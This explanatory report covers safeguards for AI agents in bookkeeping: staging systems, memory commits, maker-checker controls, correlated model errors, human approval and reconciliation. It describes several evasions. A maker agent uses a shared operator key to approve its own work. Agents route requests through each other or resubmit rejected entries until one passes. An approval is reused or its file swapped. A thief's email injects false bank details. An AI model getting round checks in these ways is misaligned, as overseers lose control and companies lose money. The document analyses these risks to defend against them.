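In the original scheme, programmers wrote the compensations in advance for steps they knew, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted sagas to groups of agents that plan and act together. Their system pairs each operation with a compensating one and keeps a graph of the dependencies between operations. In their main example, agents book flights, hotels and a train for a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. If a flight booking fails, the system uses the graph to find and cancel the hotel and train bookings that depend on it. Because models are unreliable at checking their own work, separate agents check it, each with only a short text to keep track of.

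Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems in March 2025. In one, a family must sit down to dinner at 6 p.m., someone must always watch the oven, and one guest's flight lands three hours late. Claude 3.7 on its own produced a new plan that left the oven unattended and moved dinner to 6:30. SagaLLM stores such constraints outside the conversation so that the model can't lose them, and Chang and Geng report that it kept to them much better. The result is useful evidence about planning, but it provides little evidence about undoing entries in a real ledger.

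*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on prompts to find the compensating operation and its inputs, since a model can invent either. If the agent reverses invoice 4417 instead of 4471, it adds a valid but wrong entry to the records and leaves the original mistake in place. It seems safer for the company to write the reversal together with each typed operation, and for the tool that posts an invoice to save the entry number its reversal will need.

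*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Cordon: staging the whole task

Staging avoids much of this trouble because it leaves less to undo. The agent works in a separate copy or queue, and nothing reaches the live record until a person or program has checked it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built such a system and describe it in *Cordon*. Their example is an agent that investigates a computer outage. It reads log files that contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note on the repair, and posts a message to the engineers on call. Each action is reasonable by itself, but together they may leak the key.

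Cordon handles the task like this:

1. **Opening the transaction.** Cordon sits between the model and its tools, and it attaches every tool call to one transaction that covers the whole task. If a tool can't describe what it will change, Cordon either refuses the call or records that it went outside the protected area.
2. **Shadow state.** When the agent writes its note, Cordon saves the note in a separate version of the workspace. The agent's later reads come from that version, so it sees its own changes and nobody else does.
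3. **Effect outbox.** When the agent posts its message, Cordon puts the message in a queue, along with its destination and an idempotency key.
4. **Lineage.** Cordon labels every result that a tool returns and records what the agent derived from it. Here the record runs from the log files to the summary and from the summary to the message.
5. **Validation.** Cordon then examines the staged changes, the queue and the lineage together, and compares them with the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy. The lineage shows that the message came from a file with a secret in it, even if the agent has reworded the secret.
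6. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon moves the staged changes into the real workspace and releases the messages. If it fails, Cordon discards both.

Staging delays the release of a message until after the check, but Cordon can't recall the message once it's released. If the computer crashes during the release, Cordon sends the message again only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Without that evidence, it marks the case for audit or compensation.

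Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent committed a violation in all 45. The researchers also tested adapted versions of existing defences, such as filters on tool calls and outgoing text. These defences stopped 14 violations, missed 26, and detected five only after the damage. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

However, Chen and colleagues built the workflows themselves and adapted the rival defences. The workflows cover five kinds of risk, all involving leaked secrets, writes to sensitive files or mass deletions. In one, a harmless-looking helper command adds a line to a file that controls remote access. Cordon has rules for these risks, so a perfect score shows that the mechanism works when the rules cover the risk. None of the 45 workflows tested an entry like the van repair, where the agent is allowed to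 make the change but gets the account wrong.

Cordon rolled back a failed step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could resume correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git, the standard version-control tool for software, took 11 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences. A more thorough Git clean-up took 22 milliseconds and let the task resume in 12 of the 15 trials. On samples from two standard benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

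This prototype stages files. To protect its ledger in the same way, a company would need a database that can give each task its own copy.

### ACID-Agent: consistency as a confidence score

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) goes further and offers agents a version of all four ACID guarantees. Its system, ACID-Agent, analyses data in repeated cycles of exploring the files, running code and validating the result. If validation fails, it discards the attempt and tries again.

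In the main result, ACID-Agent correctly answered 74.6% of the 104 data-analysis questions in the KramaBench test, compared with 64.0% for the coding agent Claude Code, when both ran the model Qwen3.5. A wrong answer in this test harms no record, so the gain of 10.6 percentage points doesn't measure how much damage the system prevented. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the gain shrank to 3.2 points. ACID-Agent also needed about 23 coding steps per task with Qwen3.5, compared with nine for Claude Code.

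What Sun and colleagues call semantic consistency is much weaker than consistency in a database. ACID-Agent looks for execution errors, asks a model to criticise the work, and calculates a confidence score. The score comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token of a piece of text:

confidence = exp((log p1 + log p2 + … + log pn) / n)

For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence is 0.6. ACID-Agent calculates this confidence for the important parts of the agent's code, once with the evidence from the exploration and once without. If the evidence changes the confidence too little, the code probably isn't based on it, and the agent tries again. The commercial services that run the large models don't reveal token probabilities, so Sun and colleagues took them from a separate model with only 0.6 billion parameters. They also set the thresholds themselves.

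This is a sensible way to catch code that ignores the data. But a confidence score only makes some errors less likely to pass, whereas a balance rule rejects every entry whose debits and credits differ. A model could easily rate "van, £900, equipment" as plausible after reading the invoice.

Another result from Sun and colleagues may matter more for record-keeping. When they let failed attempts stay in the workspace and in the agent's memory, the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. Discarding failed work seems to help the agent as well as the people who use the record.

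### MemTX: committing what the agent believes

Agents often keep notes between tasks and share them with other agents. Suppose an agent reads the thief's email and writes a note that supplier 88 has a new bank account. The company blocks the change to the supplier file but doesn't delete the note, and a month later another agent uses it to make a payment.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, treat notes of this kind as changes that also need a commit. In their example, a support agent looks up order 841 and notes that the customer can have a refund. MemTX first stores the note as tentative. Before committing it, MemTX checks that:

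- the agent is confident enough or the source is authoritative
- the note is still in date
- the note doesn't conflict with a newer or more authoritative one
- nothing it depends on is being withdrawn

While a note is still tentative, MemTX blocks irreversible actions such as refunds. If someone later withdraws a committed note, MemTX also withdraws the beliefs derived from it and sets aside affected summaries for rebuilding. It flags any refund the agent has already paid, but it can't recover the money.

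Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight alternatives, using five models. In 24 simulated refund cases, MemTX was the only method that caused no harm with any of the models. They also rebuilt Cordon and ran it on 90 memory tasks. It succeeded on 58–67% of them, depending on the model, while MemTX succeeded on 76–96%. This comparison puts Cordon at a disadvantage because its designers never meant it to manage memory. Li and colleagues also wrote the tasks themselves.

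They also report two failures. In one set of cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without saying where it came from. MemTX traces information through the sources that agents declare, so it had nothing to trace, and every method failed every case. In the other, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated note, but the agent tried again in a new transaction. That transaction began after the newer note had been committed, so MemTX no longer treated the outdated note as late and could let it through. Retrying after a rejection is ordinary behaviour, so an agent could do this without being malicious.

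### The case for changing the data environment

Cordon and MemTX both put their protection outside the model. Columbia University's DAPLab has made the general argument for doing so. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the lab's point that the harm from a bad failure has no limit, and argue that a better model improves the average result without limiting the worst one. They think companies won't trust agents with important work while a disaster remains plausible, however rare. In their view, the limit has to come from the databases, files and services the agent works in, which they call the data environment.

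They want this environment to provide branching and data flow control. Branching gives the agent an isolated copy of the data to work on, much like Cordon's shadow state. Data flow control restricts how the agent may derive new data from existing data. DAPLab's *Data Flow Control* (2026) explains why branching isn't enough, with the example of an agent that turns a table of receipts into a table of tax-deductible expenses. US law allows a deduction of only 50% for business meals. An ordinary constraint on the expenses table can't enforce this limit, because the category "meal" appears only in the receipts table. An agent working in an isolated branch could therefore still deduct the full price of a business meal.

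DAPLab's system rewrites each database query to also check where the new rows come from. One rule removes any meal expense above 50%. Another stops the whole query unless every new expense comes from a receipt with the same identifier, so the agent can't make up a purchase. In one test, the added check increased the running time of a 100-millisecond query by only 0.11 milliseconds.

The lab also asked two leading models to judge whether queries broke the meal rule. Five out of ten queries did, and GPT-5.5 reached the best accuracy, 50%, by rejecting every query. The lab gave the models only the rule, the query and its results, and they might well have done better with the receipt behind each new expense. Even so, it makes little sense to use a model for this check, because a database can do it exactly and with very little computation.

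MemTX offers some independent support for the argument, since in its tests a capable model didn't make up for a weaker environment. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, a version of Cordon with added repair did about as well as MemTX on the main tasks but still caused harm in a quarter of the refund cases.

But the claim about adoption looks doubtful, since banks have already given work to more than a hundred agents without such guarantees. The guarantees are also narrow. If an agent copies the receipts into an intermediate table and creates the expenses from there, the current system loses the link between the expenses and the receipts, a gap DAPLab is working on. The meal rule also won't apply to a dinner that someone has labelled "office supplies".

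### Delay, merging and the meaning of correct

Staging delays the effect of an agent's work. In Cordon's tests, approving every risky task raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, or 22.7%. Excluding waiting time, tasks ran about a quarter faster than unprotected ones, which implies that approval took around 12 seconds. A person who compares an invoice with the order and the supplier's history would need longer, and the company must also decide who that person is.

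While changes wait, everyone else works from the old record. That may be fine for an invoice due in 30 days but could be dangerous for a drug order. A hospital could hold back only irreversible actions and let everything else commit, as MemTX does. The record would then stay current, but people might rely on unchecked entries. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* also raises the concern that making reversible steps very easy to undo changes how agents and people treat irreversible ones.

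The live record also changes while a task waits. Two staged purchases can each pass validation in their own copies and still overspend a shared budget once the company merges them. The budget test therefore has to run again at commit, and one agent may have to redo its work. A two-hour wait for approval leaves far more time for such conflicts than two minutes of thinking. Concurrent work complicates sagas too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents' actions interleave, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

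Current databases can't supply copies (branches) on the scale some researchers want. DAPLab's *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a test in which an agent explores many alternatives and keeps the promising ones. The database Neon finished 33 of the 1,000 steps before it reached its limit of 20 active branches. Dolt finished 170 before reaching a two-hour time limit.

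An accounts-payable agent would need far fewer branches, but waiting for approval could still leave hundreds open at once. At 2,000 entries in an eight-hour day, the invented company starts about four a minute. If each entry takes five minutes and has its own branch, about 20 branches are open at once. If each waits two hours for approval, 500 are open. For simple entries, a queue of drafts like the one Microsoft's Payables Agent produces would be enough, without any branches.

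The hardest requirement is a validator that can identify a correct entry. Cordon's rules about secrets and mass deletions would suit almost any company, but whether work on the van counts as a repair or an improvement depends on accounting policy and on what the mechanic did. If the agent takes the same steps to make the right entry as the wrong one, a validator that checks only those steps can't tell them apart.

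### What staging does to the six errors

| Error | Does staging stop it? | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Half-posted invoice | Yes | The crash comes before commit, so the live ledger never receives the first half |
| Bill paid twice | Partly | The bank must recognise the idempotency key |
| Colleague's correction overwritten | Only with a version check | The check must run again at commit |
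| Van repair booked as equipment | Usually not | A rule or a reviewer must know the right account |
| Thief's bank details | Often | The lineage must lead back to the email, and a rule must forbid such a source |
| Invented bank charges | Only with a rule about sources | Every charge must come from a line on the bank's own statement |

Staging can prevent a double payment if the agent creates both instructions before release, because a validator can compare them in the queue. After release, the company depends on the bank to catch duplicates. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* points out that a sender can't make up for the receiver's missing duplicate check just by saving its own request.

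The biggest improvement over ordinary constraints is in the case of the thief's bank details. An ordinary constraint would accept the account number because it is well formed, but a system that records lineage can also detect that the number came from an outside email. Cordon has a rule against letting untrusted input justify a sensitive change, although Chen and colleagues didn't test it on supplier records.

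Lineage may be hard to establish when an action depends on the model's judgement rather than on text copied from a document. If the agent reads ten documents and then types an account number, software can search the documents for that number. But any of the ten may have influenced a judgement, so a cautious system would have to treat them all as sources. Since most accounts-payable work starts with something a supplier sent, such a system would flag a large share of ordinary tasks.

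For the van repair, staging helps mainly by giving a reviewer time. The reviewer may be no better at spotting the wrong account before the commit than after it, but before the commit nobody has calculated depreciation on the £900 or included it in a profit figure, so correcting the error takes one edit to a draft.

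## Separation of duties when the maker or the checker is an AI

Someone still has to decide whether an entry waiting in staging is right. Under separation of duties, that cannot be the person or program that made the entry. In the full arrangement, one party proposes a change, another approves it, and a third holds the asset or keeps the books. At the invented company, a clerk might enter invoices, a manager approve them, and a treasurer release the money. A dishonest clerk could still enter an invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist, but the money would go out only if the manager and the treasurer each missed the fraud or joined in. The same division also catches honest mistakes, provided the manager reads the invoice.

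### Fixed roles and the maker-checker rule

A company can fix the roles in advance, so that nobody who can change a supplier's bank details can ever release a payment. Or it can let several people both enter and approve transactions, as long as nobody approves their own entry. Banks call this per-transaction rule maker-checker.

*ContextNest* (2026) describes a system for controlling the documents that AI agents may rely on. It formally defines a rule that the author of a document version can't publish it, even if that author is a senior reviewer. The system enforces this rule when it changes the document's status, rather than in the user interface, so a faulty app can't bypass it.

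Maker-checker needs only two people, but it checks each entry separately. Suppose Anna changes supplier 88's bank account and Ben approves the change. Ben then enters an invoice from supplier 88, and Anna approves it. Neither approved their own entry, yet between them they controlled the whole payment. Two employees would have to conspire to steal money this way, but one false email in a shared mailbox could mislead two copies of a language model into making the same entries and approvals. Fixed roles therefore seem more important for agents than for staff. An agent that enters invoices should have no way to change bank details, whoever approves the change.

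### Two names for one party

Both methods compare identities. This works well enough for staff, because a login usually belongs to one person with their own judgement. With agents, the software may count two identities where there is only one party.

This can happen when one agent has a broad credential. Suppose a finance director, tired of routine approvals, lets the agent use the director's login for small invoices. The agent enters an invoice under its own name and approves it under the director's. The software accepts the entry because the two names differ, and the organisation chart still shows two separate jobs. PYMNTS warned of this kind of collapse of financial controls into one identity. The shared login also makes it harder to tell later who approved what.

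Separation of duties can also fail with two agents. The company might set up one agent to make entries and another to check them, each with its own login, but run both from a single operator account. Anyone with the key to that account can rewrite either agent's instructions or act as either one, so a maker agent that finds the key can approve its own work. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, cites an industry analysis with a similar warning, that agents can get round the ban on people approving their own requests by routing requests through each other.

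The maker also shouldn't control when the checker runs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) adapts an engineering standard on independent verification to software written by agents. Under its rules, the program that runs the builder may not start, configure or stop the verifier. The verifier also reports defects but doesn't repair them, because a verifier that makes repairs becomes a second builder.

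Control over the checker matters because a maker that can keep resubmitting a wrong entry is more likely to get it approved. Suppose a checker catches a particular wrong entry 90% of the time, and its answer varies independently from one attempt to the next. A maker that submits the entry once has a 10% chance of getting it through. If it can submit the entry up to ten times, its chance of approval rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A maker may do this without meaning to deceive, as the agent that resubmitted a rejected note to MemTX may have.

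An agent must therefore be unable to get around a rejection. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a design in which the agent's model only suggests actions, and code outside the model authorises them, sends them for approval or denies them. After a denial, the agent must stop or escalate, and it may not try again through another tool or agent. The code also checks permissions again whenever one agent hands work to another. In *L3M* (2026), an agent can create other agents and grant them rights, but it can never grant rights to itself.

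The approval must also apply to one exact entry. Otherwise the checker could approve a £900 draft, and the maker could change it to £9,000 before posting. Jing built a system with separate parts to plan, approve, execute and audit an agent's actions. The first version checked only the description of the approved action, so an agent could swap the file afterwards. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Jing fixed both problems by tying each approval to the exact bytes and making it expire after one use. Testing revealed these and two other defects, all of which the design review had missed, so a company probably shouldn't trust its own approval system until someone has tried to cheat it.

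### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Even with separate logins and a secure approval system, a checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the maker. Suppose 20 of the company's 2,000 daily entries are wrong. A checker that catches 90% of errors, and whose mistakes are independent of the maker's, misses two a day.

Now suppose the checker shares half of the maker's blind spots. Ten of the 20 errors look right to the checker and get through. The checker catches nine of the other ten. That leaves 11 wrong entries a day, or 0.55%, which is more than five times as many.

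In general, if e is the maker's error rate, s is the share of its errors that fall in a shared blind spot, and c is the share of the remaining errors that the checker catches, then:

error rate after checking = e × (s + (1 − s) × (1 − c))

The table keeps e at 1% and c at 90%. The last column adds another checker that has the same blind spots and also catches 90% of whatever lies outside them.

| Share of blind spots in common | Still wrong after one checker | Still wrong after two such checkers |
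|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% (2 a day) | 0.01% (1 every five days) |
| A quarter | 0.325% (6.5 a day) | 0.2575% (about 5 a day) |
| Half | 0.55% (11 a day) | 0.505% (about 10 a day) |
| All | 1% (20 a day) | 1% (20 a day) |

When maker and checker share half of their blind spots, raising the checker's catch rate from 90% to 99% reduces the remaining errors only from 0.55% to 0.505%. Reducing the overlap from half to a quarter, at a 90% catch rate, reduces them to 0.325%. So once the checker is reasonably good, finding one that shares fewer of the maker's blind spots helps more than raising the catch rate.

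### Evidence that language models share errors

The overlap is hard to measure in a real ledger, but researchers have measured something close to it on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, it counted how often they gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time, but many pairs matched far more often. Two related Llama models from Meta matched on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. A Google model and one from the firm Writer matched on 99.87%, although neither company had publicly stated a direct connection between them.

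More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors, so a company that buys two excellent models may not prevent the checker from repeating the maker's mistakes. Part of the effect may come from faulty answer keys, since two models that are both right will appear to share an error if the key is wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise argues that similarity between capable models makes one AI less effective at overseeing another.

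Newer studies also found different models making the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) found two accounting tasks on which two leading models made the same mistake.

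The 87% describes what happens once models have failed on the same question, so it differs from the s in the formula, which also depends on how often they fail together. It still matters a lot to a company that compares two models' answers. If both are wrong in different ways, the comparison shows a disagreement that a person can investigate, but if both choose the same wrong account, it gives nobody a reason to look.

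### A different model, different evidence or a fixed program

The Colombian results look less discouraging if the company uses disagreement between models as an alarm instead of taking a vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. The best model was wrong on 9.5%, which means that some other model had the right answer for at least 83% of its errors. A rule that sent every disagreement to a person would have flagged all of those errors, but also many correct answers, because one mistaken model out of 15 is enough to cause a disagreement. A second model's disagreement is therefore a useful reason to check an entry again, but its agreement is weak evidence that the entry is right.

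Giving the checker different evidence seems to help more. Benchek and colleagues used a model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, to grade thousands of answers to accounting tasks. It compared each answer with a list of criteria that experts had written for the task, such as the correct total for a group of bills. The researchers checked its grades against those of human graders on 1,687 criteria. Of the 867 that the answers had failed, the model caught 839, or 97%. It graded as well as Claude Opus 4.8. Yet the best model that took the test, Claude Fable 5, met only 56.4% of the criteria on average. A model that has an expert's criteria to compare against can evidently check work that stronger models often get wrong.

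A company can't know in advance how tomorrow's invoices should be recorded, but it can often check the entries against documents that the maker didn't write. For the van repair, these might be the garage's job sheet and the company's list of vehicles. A checker that sees only the maker's summary ("van equipment, £900") can check whether the summary makes sense, but not whether it is true. *Who Verifies the Builder?* recommends deciding what evidence the work must satisfy before the verifier sees the work. In accounts payable, the checker could choose an account from the job sheet without seeing the maker's choice, and a simple program could compare the two. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) argues for a separate checking layer with access to the organisation's data, because some rules depend on facts that the agent's model isn't given.

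A fixed program doesn't share a language model's misconceptions, although it may have its own bugs. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) ranks exact tests as the best way to check an agent's work, followed by written rules and then a second model that scores the work. It ranks human approval last and treats it as supervision rather than a check.

Jing's experiments support the preference for fixed rules, at least for security. Three models were told to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and then judged 150 cases five times each. They allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval and allowed all of them. Repeated judgements of the same case agreed only 49–71% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, so a rejected request could plausibly be approved if it were submitted again.

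Jing's own system used fixed rules instead and reduced the success rate of attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%. Much of the final reduction came from a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach on the computer. An otherwise identical version without the sandbox let 30.8% of attacks through. The complete system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. These were mostly commands to delete or change files, where a program can recognise a forbidden target, but there is no such target when a repair is booked as equipment.

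### People as checkers

The obvious alternative is to have a person approve the agent's entries. People know things the model doesn't, and they can phone the garage. But after approving many requests, they tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. They also tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence points against it, which is called automation bias.

An approver at the invented company who looked at everything would see 99 correct entries for every wrong one. Having a model screen the entries first doesn't necessarily fix this. If the model catches 18 of the 20 daily errors but also flags 2% of the 1,980 correct entries, the approver receives about 58 flags a day, of which 40 are false alarms. After a few weeks, the approver might naturally begin each review by assuming that the flag is wrong. In the trial of wrong-patient orders by Adelman and colleagues,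 a routine click to confirm the patient's details prevented far fewer errors than typing them in.

People can miss even obvious errors. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the error, including one whose job was to check the transaction, and a third caught it 90 minutes after it posted (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). The amount was more than 500 times Citigroup's market value, so a simple upper limit would have rejected it.

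According to Fortune (2025), the third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. This employee was looking at different evidence, which may matter more than having a third reviewer. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later. No money left the bank because the error was between two of its own ledger accounts, and Citigroup says other controls would have stopped any outgoing payment. Lake also reports that the bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before.

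In 2020, Citigroup meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them $900 million. Three people had approved the payment. Because the money had reached outsiders, the bank could not just reverse an entry in its own books, and Lake reports a two-year legal battle and a $400 million fine. If three approvers each caught 90% of errors independently, only one wrong payment in 1,000 would get past them all. But approvers who work from the same screen, with the same understanding of what it means, are not independent. Each may also check less carefully because two others will look. A company that adds a third approver to an AI agent's payments should therefore consider what information that approver will have that the others lack.

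Agreement between people and an AI is also hard to interpret. In a Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic recommends whether to renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For the rest, the reviewing physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed that request. Agreement rose to 97% when cases approved by either physician were counted.

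The second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. The first physician may have been too cautious, or the second may have deferred to the AI, and we can't tell which from the percentages. Doctronic could find out by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to the review queue and counting how many the physicians catch. An accounts department could do the same with its staged entries, as long as it removes the false ones before committing the rest. A separate problem is that Doctronic pays the reviewers, but the state has started an independent review, which should help.

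### Utah's exchange of checking for volume

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI issue initial prescriptions. The company, Nolla Health, treats acne and charges from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). That price leaves little money for a physician to examine every case, and the pilot reduces these checks in three stages.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives this schedule:

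1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For the next stage, covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a somewhat different account, with approval by two independent physicians at first, then weekly reviews, and finally monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. A pilot can leave the first stage only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed none of the conditions that require it to stop. Whether a pilot meets the 95% threshold can depend on how the company counts agreement. Doctronic's pilot has different terms, but its 91% figure would fall short and its 97% figure would pass.

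The biggest change comes at the second stage, when the physician starts reviewing prescriptions after they are issued instead of approving them beforehand. The physician can still find an error, but the patient may already be using the cream. Sampling then reduces the chance of finding the error at all. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, ten of them wrong. A 10% sample will contain one of the ten on average, and about a third of the time it will contain none. Over a year, the samples give a fair estimate of the error rate, but most of the wrong prescriptions are never reviewed. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that in pilots like these, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

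Utah has kept the stakes low to make up for this. Nolla's AI may prescribe only approved creams and gels, and must turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected. A critical failure sends the pilot back to full review. The office also says it is less willing to test a use where errors are more harmful or harder to undo. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the refill pilot's first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Utah has since required each group of medications to complete its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, which is sensible because a good record on blood-pressure drugs is weak evidence of how the AI will handle antidepressants.

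An accounts department could copy the better parts of this design. It might require approval for every change of bank details, because a mistake could send money to a stranger, and check only a sample of small invoices from long-standing suppliers. But an agent's good record only covers the cases it has already handled, and the first fraudulent email could arrive after months of clean results, when reviewers are checking only samples.

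### What a second party does for the six errors

A second party is most useful for catching the thief's bank details (error 5), provided it calls the supplier on the phone number already on file. A human checker who reads only the email will see an ordinary request. A second agent that reads it might follow the thief's instructions, as the first did.

To catch the van repair booked as equipment (error 4), the checker needs the garage's job sheet and a clear accounting policy, and should choose an account before seeing the maker's choice. A second copy of the same model, given the same invoice, could easily choose equipment again.

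When a bill is paid twice (error 2), the checker may never see the second payment. The manager approves one payment of £3,000, and the payment tool sends it again after losing the bank's reply. A single-use approval prevents this only if the tool marks the approval as used before the first attempt. To retry, the tool must then ask for a new approval, and the checker has to find out from the bank whether the first payment arrived.

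A checker can stop the agent from overwriting a colleague's correction (error 3) if the approval screen shows the current record beside the proposed one, because the change from 30 days back to 60 is then visible. If the screen shows only the agent's version, 60 days looks normal. A version check takes less effort than an approval and is more reliable. A checker can't prevent the half-posted invoice (error 1), because the server fails after the approval.

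Separation can also stop the invented bank charges (error 6), if the agent that posts entries isn't allowed to explain differences between the ledger and the bank statement. Whoever approves the £410 must look for it on the statement. Comparing the proposed charges with the difference won't expose the error, because the agent chose the amount to make them match.

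## Reconciliation: comparing the record with independent evidence

An approver sees only the entries the agent proposes, so can't notice an invoice the agent never posted. Reconciliation can reveal the missing invoice because it compares a whole record with another record of the same facts. It also happens after the entries are committed, so the company has another chance to find mistakes that got past the database and the approver.

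### A bank reconciliation, step by step

At the end of the month, the invented company's ledger shows £48,235 in its bank account, while the bank's statement shows £50,900. This is normal, since the two records rarely agree on any given day. The person or program doing the reconciliation works through the difference like this:

1. **Pair the lines.** The reconciler gets the statement directly from the bank and pairs each line with a ledger entry of the same amount, with a matching reference and a similar date.
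2. **Allow for timing.** Some ledger entries have no partner because the bank hasn't processed them yet. Here, these are £4,300 of payments sent on the last day and a £1,200 cheque from a customer. The bank's figure becomes £50,900 − £4,300 + £1,200 = £47,800.
3. **Add what the ledger lacks.** The statement includes a £25 bank fee that nobody has entered. The company enters it, and the ledger's figure becomes £48,210.
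4. **Compare the two figures.** They should now be equal, but the ledger is still £410 higher.
5. **Find the cause.** One ledger entry remains unexplained, a £410 receipt from a customer. The agent entered the receipt twice, but the bank received the money once. A compensating entry removes the duplicate, and both figures are £47,800.

At step 2, the reconciler could easily have mistaken the duplicate receipt for money on its way to the bank. The figures would then have agreed, but only for a while, because the money would never arrive. Careful reconcilers therefore check that last month's items in transit have since appeared on a bank statement.

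In error 6, the agent covers up the same £410 difference by entering invented bank charges instead of removing the duplicate receipt. The ledger's cash is then right, but profit is £410 too low, and the customer's account shows £410 more than the customer has paid, so the company may never ask for that money. Comparing totals can't reveal any of this. The statement has no line matching either the second receipt or the charge, so a line-by-line comparison reveals both, provided the reconciler doesn't clear them against each other just because they add up to zero.

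If the agent pays a £3,000 bill twice (error 2) but records only one payment, the second payment on the bank statement has no matching entry in the ledger. If it records both, every line matches and the bank reconciliation succeeds. To find the error, the company would then have to compare its ledger with the supplier's statement of account, which should show a £3,000 overpayment.

### Matching the order, the receipt and the invoice

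A three-way match takes place before payment. Suppose the company orders 40 chairs at £50 each. The warehouse counts 38 on arrival, and the supplier sends an invoice for 40 chairs at £52, or £2,080. The company makes three comparisons:

1. It compares the price on the invoice with the price on the order, and finds that the supplier has charged £2 too much per chair.
2. It compares the quantity on the invoice with the warehouse's count, and finds that two chairs are missing.
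3. It compares the count with the order, to make sure that it received what it asked for and no more.

The company owes £1,900 for 38 chairs at £50 each, so it holds the invoice until someone has settled the other £180 with the supplier. Companies let small differences through because querying a £3 difference costs more than £3. Even a 2% price tolerance, though, could let through up to £100,000 in overcharges on £5 million of purchases a year.

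The match is useful because different people produced the three records: a buyer wrote the order, a warehouse worker counted the chairs, and the supplier wrote the invoice. If one agent writes the order and also records the delivery, much of this protection is lost. An agent that copies the delivery quantity from the invoice will enter 40 chairs even if fewer arrived, and all the quantities will agree. The match is also weaker for services, such as a van repair, because there are no goods for a warehouse worker to count.

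After a thief's email has tricked the agent into changing a supplier's bank details (error 5), the supplier's next invoice still passes the match because the order, the goods and the amount are all genuine. Many suppliers print their account number on their invoices, so the company could also compare that number with the one in its supplier file. This wouldn't help if the thief also sent a false invoice for goods that had really arrived.

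### Why the second record has to be independent

Reconciliation finds an error only if the error makes two independent records differ. This can fail in two ways.

Reconciliation can miss an error when the second record doesn't cover the fact in question. A bank statement shows amounts, dates and payees, but not the accounts in which the company records its spending. The bank reconciliation therefore comes out the same whether the agent records the £900 van repair as a repair or as equipment (error 4).

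Two records can also agree because both contain the same error. Hospitals compare the list of drugs in a patient's chart with other sources, such as the pharmacy's records. If an agent enters nifedipine instead of ibuprofen and the pharmacy dispenses it from that order, the two records agree. The patient's own account of what the doctor prescribed is better evidence because it didn't come from the chart. In accounting, comparing the ledger with its backup, or with a report that the agent produced from it, won't reveal this kind of error.

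### Errors that a trial balance misses

The oldest routine check on a ledger is the trial balance, which lists every account's balance and tests whether total debits equal total credits. It would find the half-posted invoice (error 1), because debits would exceed credits by £1,200. But it compares the ledger only with itself, and accounting textbooks list the kinds of error it misses. One is the error of principle, in which an entry is in the wrong type of account, such as an asset account instead of an expense account.

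| Kind of error | Example | Why the totals still match | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The agent never enters a £600 invoice | The debit and the credit are both missing | The supplier's statement of account |
| Wrong account | The agent records a payment to supplier 88 under supplier 89 | The amounts are right | Both suppliers' statements |
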